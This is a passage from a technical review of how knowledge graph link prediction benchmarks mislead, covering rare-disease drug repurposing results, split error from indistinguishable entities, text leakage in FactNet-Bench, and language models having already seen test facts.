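RESCAL was the best embedding model on the Orphanet pairs, and it put the right answer in the top ten about once in 32 queries. Training on the cold-start splits didn't help, since its MRR on Orphanet never exceeded 0.016. GCNmax on BioKG fell even further, from 0.54 on the random split to 0.002 on 292 Orphanet pairs. (Hetionet had only 12 usable pairs, too few to say much.)

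Brière and colleagues attribute part of the gap to sparse data. Drugs in the random test set have a median of 1,196 links in the training data, compared with 529 for drugs in the Orphanet set. For diseases, the medians are 41 and 33. Within the random test set, all models did better when the drug or the disease had more than ten known indications.

A lack of known indications can't be the whole explanation, though. In the disease cold start, the test diseases have no known indications, yet RESCAL's MRR is more than five times its MRR on Orphanet. The cold-start diseases come from the same collection of indications as the training data, and many may resemble a common disease whose drugs are in that data. Different curators compiled Orphanet's pairs for a different purpose, so the Orphanet score reflects both the change of source and the difficulty of rare diseases. The study can't separate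 these two effects.

The result is still a serious warning for drug repurposing. Someone who chose a model for its Hits@10 of 46% would expect a useful list of candidates, but would almost never get one for rare diseases. Brière and colleagues recommend splits by date and test sets that the research community curates independently. Splits by date will be difficult because many facts in the field have no reliable date, as the ogbl-biokg team found.

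### Entities that the training data can't tell apart

Entities with few training facts cause another problem, which lowers scores instead of raising them. Suppose the only training fact about each of three films is its director, who is the same person for all three. The test set credits one composer with the music for films A and B and another with the music for film C. A model that learns only from links cannot tell the films apart, so it can only guess which one the second composer worked on.

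In *Estimating Data Split Error for Training Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Suchorab, Wojnicki and Bielecki (2026) call this split error and estimate it for whole datasets. They group entities that could swap places without changing the graph, first using only the training triples and then adding the test triples. An entity's score is the size of its final group divided by the size of its training group. Films A and B each score 2/3 because they remain a pair, and film C scores 1/3. The estimated error for each test triple is 1 minus the average score of its head and tail. If film C's composer is unambiguous, with a score of 1, the estimated error for the triple linking the two is 1 − (1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3.

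To check the estimates, Suchorab and colleagues trained 12 embedding models and tested them with and without the triples that contain an ambiguous entity. The table gives their average results for five datasets.

| Dataset | Test triples | With an ambiguous entity | Estimated error | MRR before removal | MRR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia50 | 2,095 | 521 | 0.169 | 0.244 | 0.266 |
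| WN18RR | 2,924 | 174 | 0.043 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| WN18 | 5,000 | 18 | 0.008 | 0.770 | 0.772 |
| CoDEx-L | 30,622 | 159 | 0.003 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| FB15k-237 | 20,438 | 23 | 0.001 | 0.213 | 0.213 |

FB15k-237 and CoDEx-L are barely affected, and CoDEx-M has no ambiguous entities. WN18RR is more prone to split error than WN18, probably because the inverse triples in WN18's training set help tell rare words apart.

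The software used here also drops test triples whose entities never occur in training, which reduces WN18RR's test set from 3,134 triples to 2,924. The 210 dropped triples and the 174 ambiguous ones make up about one in eight of the original test triples, and they are partly or wholly unpredictable from links. A third of the test triples can be copied from the training data. WN18RR's MRR is therefore pushed down by some triples and up by others.

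The estimate is rough. Even on the datasets the researchers used to fit it, its predictions of the change in MRR were off by 56% on average after adjustment. Removing ambiguous triples also removes many of the least connected entities, which may be hard to predict for other reasons. These are the entities whose missing facts people want to fill in, so a test without them would be cleaner but less like real use.

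### Equivalent statements and text that contains the answer

A model that reads text could tell the three films apart by their titles and descriptions, but the text may also state the test fact. FactNet-Bench, a set of tests built from Wikidata and Wikipedia, tries to control both this leakage and ordinary duplication. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) first group Wikidata statements that express the same fact, such as a date given once to the day and once to the year. A program then assigns each whole group to training, validation or test.

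The grouping keeps duplicates on the same side of the split, but not inverses. Each group's identifier starts with the subject and the property, so as the paper describes it, "Ann's spouse is Tom" and "Tom's spouse is Ann" belong to different groups and can end up on opposite sides. The 1.7 billion statements form 1.55 billion groups, so most groups must contain only one statement. For those groups, the method works like an ordinary random split.

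Controlling for leaks in text has a larger effect. The researchers removed passages from the entity descriptions that models read if the passages had been matched to validation or test facts, and they masked wording that would reveal the answer to a query. KG-S2S, a model that generates answers as text, had an MRR of 0.298 with masking and 0.351 without it. CompGCN, a neural network that uses only the graph, scored 0.284. Masking therefore reduced the apparent benefit of reading text from 0.067 to 0.014. Some leaks may remain, because the program that matches facts to passages misses an estimated 24% of the facts stated in Wikipedia.

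Whether such text counts as leakage depends on the purpose. If Wikipedia states a fact that Wikidata lacks, extracting it is useful, and a user would have access to the same page. But the score then measures extraction from text rather than inference from other facts.

### Facts that a language model has already read

Masking can't remove what a language model learned before the test. Its training text includes much of the web and may state the held-out facts directly. Shen and colleagues turned 2,000 facts from their test split into ordinary questions for GPT-4o. In English, it answered 22.4% wrongly and refused fewer than 3%, so it got about three quarters right without seeing the graph. Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that language models are unreliable, but it also shows that the facts were not really held out. Some of the right answers may be good guesses, such as guesses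 about a person's nationality.

GLTW, which combines the graph with a language model, has the best link prediction score in the study, an MRR of 0.386. It is unclear from this result how much of GLTW's lead comes from reasoning over the graph and how much from text the language model memorized. *Towards evaluating knowledge graph construction and ontology learning with LLMs* (Paulheim, 2025) discusses the same problem for language models that build graphs.

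A split by date helps only if the test facts are newer than the language model's training text. The test triples in ogbl-wikikg2 date from 2015, so they are new to an embedding model trained on the May snapshot, but a current language model's training text may cover any of them.
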